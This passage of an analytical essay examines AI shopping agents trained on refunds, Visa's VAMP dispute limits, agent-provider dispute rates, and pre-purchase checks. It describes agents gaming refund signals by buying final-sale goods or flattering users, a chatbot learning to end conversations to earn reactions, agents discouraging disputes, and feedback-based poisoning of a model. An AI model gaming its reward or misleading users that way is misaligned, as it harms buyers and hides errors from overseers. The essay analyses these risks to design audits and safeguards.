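Liang and colleagues then showed the shopper a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met her needs, before asking for her feedback. This raised both satisfaction and the true score, and the assistant trained this way also did better in a study with human participants.

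This favors refunds as a training signal. A buyer normally asks for a refund after she has seen the product, so her request should be more reliable than a thumbs-up at checkout. But she sees only part of the outcome. If the agent pays $280 for a monitor when a suitable one costs $220 elsewhere, the purchase scores 0.79 (220 / 280) on Liang and colleagues' measure, where a perfect purchase scores 1. Neither purchase leads to a refund, so training on refunds would treat them as equally good.

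An agent could also reduce refunds without buying better products. The simplest way is to buy goods on final sale. A monitor with the wrong port would then count as a success, because the shop wouldn't refund it. The agent might also learn to prefer shops with expensive return postage, or to describe its purchases so favourably that users don't question them.

The agent might instead always choose the safe brand. Suppose users complain about 3% of purchases of a little-known $220 monitor and 1% of purchases of a famous $280 one, and the two are otherwise equally good. Over 100 purchases, choosing the famous brand avoids two complaints but costs users an extra $6,000. Even if each complaint meant that a user had lost the full $220, avoiding two would save only $440.

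Chatbots trained on users' reactions have learned similar shortcuts. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn "love" reactions, which users often give at the end of a conversation. In the most heavily optimised version, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the number of follow-up questions fell by about half. Users had presumably been reacting to thank the chatbot for its help, but the model learned to end conversations.

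*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of 15 successive versions of a social chatbot, reports several such problems. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model that predicted thumbs-ups favoured long answers over questions. An agent trained on completed purchases might likewise stop asking clarifying questions, such as which laptop the user owns. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also varied between types of conversation, so the scoring model could predict reactions from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the answer. Return data has the same weakness, since people return clothes far more often than cables.

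The chatbot's developers used these reactions only to help rank candidate answers, not as a direct training reward. They had already seen that too much optimisation could do harm. Their scoring model scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. When they released that version, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. They now treat a large gap between the two figures as a warning.

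A purchasing agent's provider could run a comparable check by auditing a random sample of purchases, including those nobody complained about. If 2% of purchases are wrong, an audit of 1,000 would find about 20 errors. At five minutes per purchase, the audit would take about 83 hours, a small workload for a company that handles a million purchases a week. The auditors can also look up what the same product cost elsewhere. If refunds fall while the audited error rate stays the same, the agent has probably learned to avoid complaints instead of mistakes.

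Complaints can also be malicious. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (*LLM Hypnosis*, 2025) showed that a single user with no special access could plant false facts in a language model through upvotes and downvotes, and that the changes persisted for all users. They didn't test refunds, but a seller could try something similar by having agents buy a rival's products and then returning them.

For these reasons, a provider would do better to investigate each refund. An engineer can repeat the request, see whether the agent makes the same mistake, fix the cause and add the case to the tests for the next version. This is slower than feeding refunds into training, but it doesn't reward the agent for buying things that can't be returned.

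### Visa's limits on merchants

Card networks already put pressure on companies that cause many disputes, but the pressure falls on merchants and their acquirers. Since 2025, Visa has done this through the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP), which combined five older programmes, according to Digital Transactions' *A Year into VAMP, Visa Issues New Dispute Resolution Tools* (2026). Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio for purchases made without the card present, such as online orders:

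VAMP ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) / settled transactions

The ratio counts cases, so a dispute over $10 weighs as much as one over $1,000. Visa lowered the limit for merchants in many regions from 2.2% to 1.5% on 1 April 2026. The limits are now:

| Who | Ratio | Minimum per month |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants in the US, Canada, the EU, Asia-Pacific and Latin America | 1.5% | 1,500 fraud reports and disputes |
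| Merchants in Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa | 2.2% | 150 fraud reports and disputes, worth $75,000 |
| Acquirers, "above standard" | 0.5% | Same minimum as for merchants in most regions |
| Acquirers, "excessive" | 0.7% | Same minimum as for merchants in most regions |

A company over the limit must take steps to reduce its ratio and may have to pay fees. According to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, by the payment processor Checkout.com, Visa generally charges $8 per dispute or fraud report when a merchant is over its limit, and $4 when an acquirer is only "above standard". There is no charge for the first breach in 12 months. An acquirer's limit applies to all of its merchants together and is much lower than a single merchant's, so the acquirer may pressure a shop, or drop it, well before the shop reaches 1.5%.

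Visa's formula does not adjust for orders placed by agents. If a user reports her agent's mistake as fraud and disputes the charge, the mistake can count twice, once as a fraud report and once as a dispute.

Suppose a US shop has 200,000 online Visa orders a month and 2,400 fraud reports and disputes, a ratio of 1.2%. Agents place 20,000 of the orders. One month, users file fraud disputes over another 300 of these agent orders because the agents bought the wrong thing. Each counts as both a fraud report and a dispute, so the total rises by 600 to 3,000 and the ratio reaches 1.5%. If this isn't the shop's first breach, the fees could come to $24,000, even though it sent every customer what the agent ordered. If the same 300 users had complained that the goods were not as described, the ratio would have been 1.35%, below the limit.

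The shop has some ways to protect itself. Disputes it settles through Rapid Dispute Resolution, Visa's automatic refund service, don't count toward its ratio, although the fraud reports still do. Fraud reports that qualify for Compelling Evidence 3.0 don't count either, but an agent's order often doesn't qualify because it comes from an unfamiliar device. PayPal shows merchants their current ratio so they can react before they reach the limit.

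The shop can't fix the agent. Chargeflow notes that the scope and limits of the user's permission are with the agent platform, not the shop. The shop can improve its product data if that caused the problem. Otherwise, its practical choices are to give refunds freely or to turn agents away. Automatic refunds help users, but they remove the disputes from Visa's ratio, so Visa has even less reason to notice that one provider's agents keep making the same mistake.

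### A dispute rate for each agent provider

Visa could calculate a similar ratio for each agent provider. It already registers the providers in its programme and can disqualify them, so it could enforce a limit. No card network appears to publish such a ratio or to have set a limit on it.

A raw rate would be unfair, since an agent that mostly books travel will cause more disputes than one that buys printer paper. It would also blame providers for bad shops. A fairer measure compares the disputes over an agent's orders with the number one would expect if people had bought the same things from the same shops themselves:

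relative dispute rate = actual disputes / expected disputes

In the example above, agents' mistakes led to 300 disputes over 20,000 orders. For simplicity, suppose that these were the only disputes over agent orders and that one provider's agents placed all the orders. If people who shop there directly dispute 0.6% of comparable orders, the expected number of disputes is 120, and the provider's relative rate is 300/120, or 2.5. The shop's own faults affect both groups, so they mostly cancel out.

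To calculate this, Visa has to know which agent placed each order. A registered provider's payment token could identify the agent even when it uses ordinary store pages. An agent that types in the user's card number would still look like the user, so providers with poor records might prefer to stay unregistered. Visa would also have to count disputes that merchants settled early. VAMP leaves these out to reward merchants for settling, but an early settlement doesn't change whether the agent made a mistake.

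The rate would also give providers a reason to discourage complaints. A provider could refund users itself, which would be welcome, or have the agent tell them that disputes rarely succeed. An agent that overpays by $60 on every monitor could still have a very low dispute rate, because hardly anyone would notice. Visa or an independent tester could look for such errors by giving each provider's agents the same test purchases and checking what they buy.

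### One fault and a million users

Delay matters much more for agents than for individual shoppers, because one fault can affect every user of the same agent. An agent that confuses two ports keeps buying the wrong monitor until its provider fixes the fault, whereas a person learns from the first wrong purchase.

Suppose an agent has a million users, each of whom buys one thing a week for $40, and a fault makes 2% of these purchases wrong. That is 20,000 wrong purchases a week. Suppose it takes five weeks to fix the fault: one for delivery, two before enough users complain, one for the complaints to reach the provider and one to find and repair the cause. By then the agent has made

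1,000,000 × 0.02 × 5 = 100,000

wrong purchases, worth $4 million.

| How long the fault lasts | Users affected by the new version | Wrong purchases | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weeks | All | 100,000 | $4,000,000 |
| One week | All | 20,000 | $800,000 |
| One day | All | About 2,900 | About $114,000 |
| Five weeks | 1% | 1,000 | $40,000 |

The last row shows the effect of giving a new version to 1% of users first. This reduces the damage more than finding the fault within a day would, and it works even if complaints take the full five weeks to arrive.

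Repairing the agent doesn't undo the 100,000 purchases. If 17% of them are corrected, as in the first section's example, about 83,000 remain uncorrected, worth $3.3 million. The share corrected might be lower because so many people would complain at once. Financial IT's *Chargebacks911 Warns AI Agents Are Creating a New Era of Dispute Risk* reports a warning from the Consumer Bankers Association that widespread agent errors could overwhelm the dispute system.

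The provider is the only party that can see all the purchases together. Once it has found the fault, it could search its logs for affected orders and contact those users, including the ones who haven't noticed a problem. It could also ask the shops to accept the returns as a group. But no shop has to agree, and each has already paid to ship the goods.

### What stock exchanges did about automated mistakes

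Stock exchanges have had to decide whether to undo thousands of automated trades at once, and they handled two famous cases very differently.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Buyers briefly disappeared from parts of the market, and some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. That evening, the exchanges decided to cancel trades at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40 p.m. This undid more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, but a sale at 59% below the earlier price stood.

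The exchanges' rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades gave them a lot of discretion in a large event, and they chose the 60% figure after the crash. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, wrote in their joint report that September that uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled could make firms less willing to trade. A firm that buys at a very low price and immediately sells elsewhere can lose heavily if an exchange cancels only the purchase.

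The SEC then approved fixed thresholds. If an event affected more than 20 stocks, exchanges would cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price. They also began to pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

Most of Knight Capital's mistaken trades in August 2012 stood because the price had moved less than the 30% required to cancel them. Cancellation depended on how far the price had moved, not on whether the buyer had meant to trade.

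According to the SEC, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails before the market opened that morning, mentioning an error in the software that later failed. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In 2013, the SEC fined Knight $12 million under its rules requiring brokers to have controls that stop erroneous orders before they reach the market. That year exchanges also introduced price bands, which prevent trades too far from a stock's recent average price. Regulators had approved them shortly before Knight's failure.

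Shops and card networks could adopt a similar rule for extreme prices. If an agent pays $2,800 for a monitor that normally costs $280, a published threshold could let the buyer cancel without a debate about what she wanted, and sellers would know the risk in advance. But there is no similar benchmark for deciding that a monitor has the wrong port. That monitor sold at a normal price, so the purchase would stand, as most of Knight's trades did.

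After both failures, regulators also relied more on preventing bad trades. Purchasing agents could have an equivalent of the five-minute pause. If an agent suddenly orders ten times as many units of a product as usual, or users start returning most of them, the provider could suspend purchases of that product until someone investigates.

### Checking before the purchase is final

The main alternatives to correction afterwards are approving each purchase, setting spending limits, and briefly holding an order before the shop ships it.

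Asking customers to approve purchases is already common. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, an order goes through once the customer clicks "Buy". This works only if customers read what they are approving, and people often don't read such requests. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and only 3% of online survey respondents could answer all the questions about what the permissions meant.

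Akhawe and Felt found more encouraging results in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), which analysed over 25 million browser warnings. Users ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious websites, but about 70% of Chrome's warnings about website certificates, many of which were false alarms. These studies are old and didn't involve shopping, where users may pay more attention because they can see a price. They still suggest that people read rare, clear warnings about a real danger much more carefully than routine requests. If an agent asks for approval 20 times a week, users will probably approve each request quickly.

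Approval also has to be worth the user's time. If she values her time at $20 an hour, spending 30 seconds on a request costs her about 17 cents. Suppose 2% of purchases are wrong and a wrong one costs her the full price. For a $40 purchase, the expected loss is 80 cents, so approval is worthwhile if she catches at least 21% of the errors (0.167 / 0.80). For a $280 monitor, catching 3% is enough. For a $5 item, the expected loss is 10 cents, so approval isn't worthwhile even if she catches every error.

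Spending limits take almost no attention, and software can enforce them. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a payment token that gives the seller limited use of the buyer's payment method. But limits don't stop bad purchases that stay within them. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* makes this point about Visa's spending caps and approved merchants.

A short hold before shipping lets the user, or software, check an order again while it can still be cancelled without return postage. Sellers already have some of the tools for this. Stripe normally takes payment immediately, but a seller can choose to take it later for agent orders, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol has a "manual review" status for orders. A shop could wait 12 hours before sending the goods, while the agent sends its user one summary of the day's orders instead of 20 separate messages.

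| | Wrong port | Over the limit | Overpriced by $60 | Duplicate order | Cost when nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each purchase | Caught if she checks the specifications | Usually caught | Caught only if she compares prices | Usually caught | Her attention every time |
| Spending limit | Missed | Caught | Missed if still under the limit | Caught if the limit covers the total | Almost none |
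| 12-hour hold | Caught if she or a second program checks | Caught if the summary shows her limit | Caught if a program searches again | Usually caught | Later delivery |
| Correction afterwards | Noticed, and undone if the shop accepts returns | Often noticed, harder to recover | Rarely noticed | Usually noticed, and undone if the shop accepts returns | None |

The hold is most useful when one fault affects many users. In the example of a million users, about 1,400 wrong orders would be waiting at any time. If the provider discovers the fault, it can cancel all of them before they ship, even for users who never opened the summary. A hold doesn't work for groceries that have to arrive within the hour, and a shop that competes on fast delivery may refuse to wait 12 hours. For those orders, the agent could run a second check before it pays.
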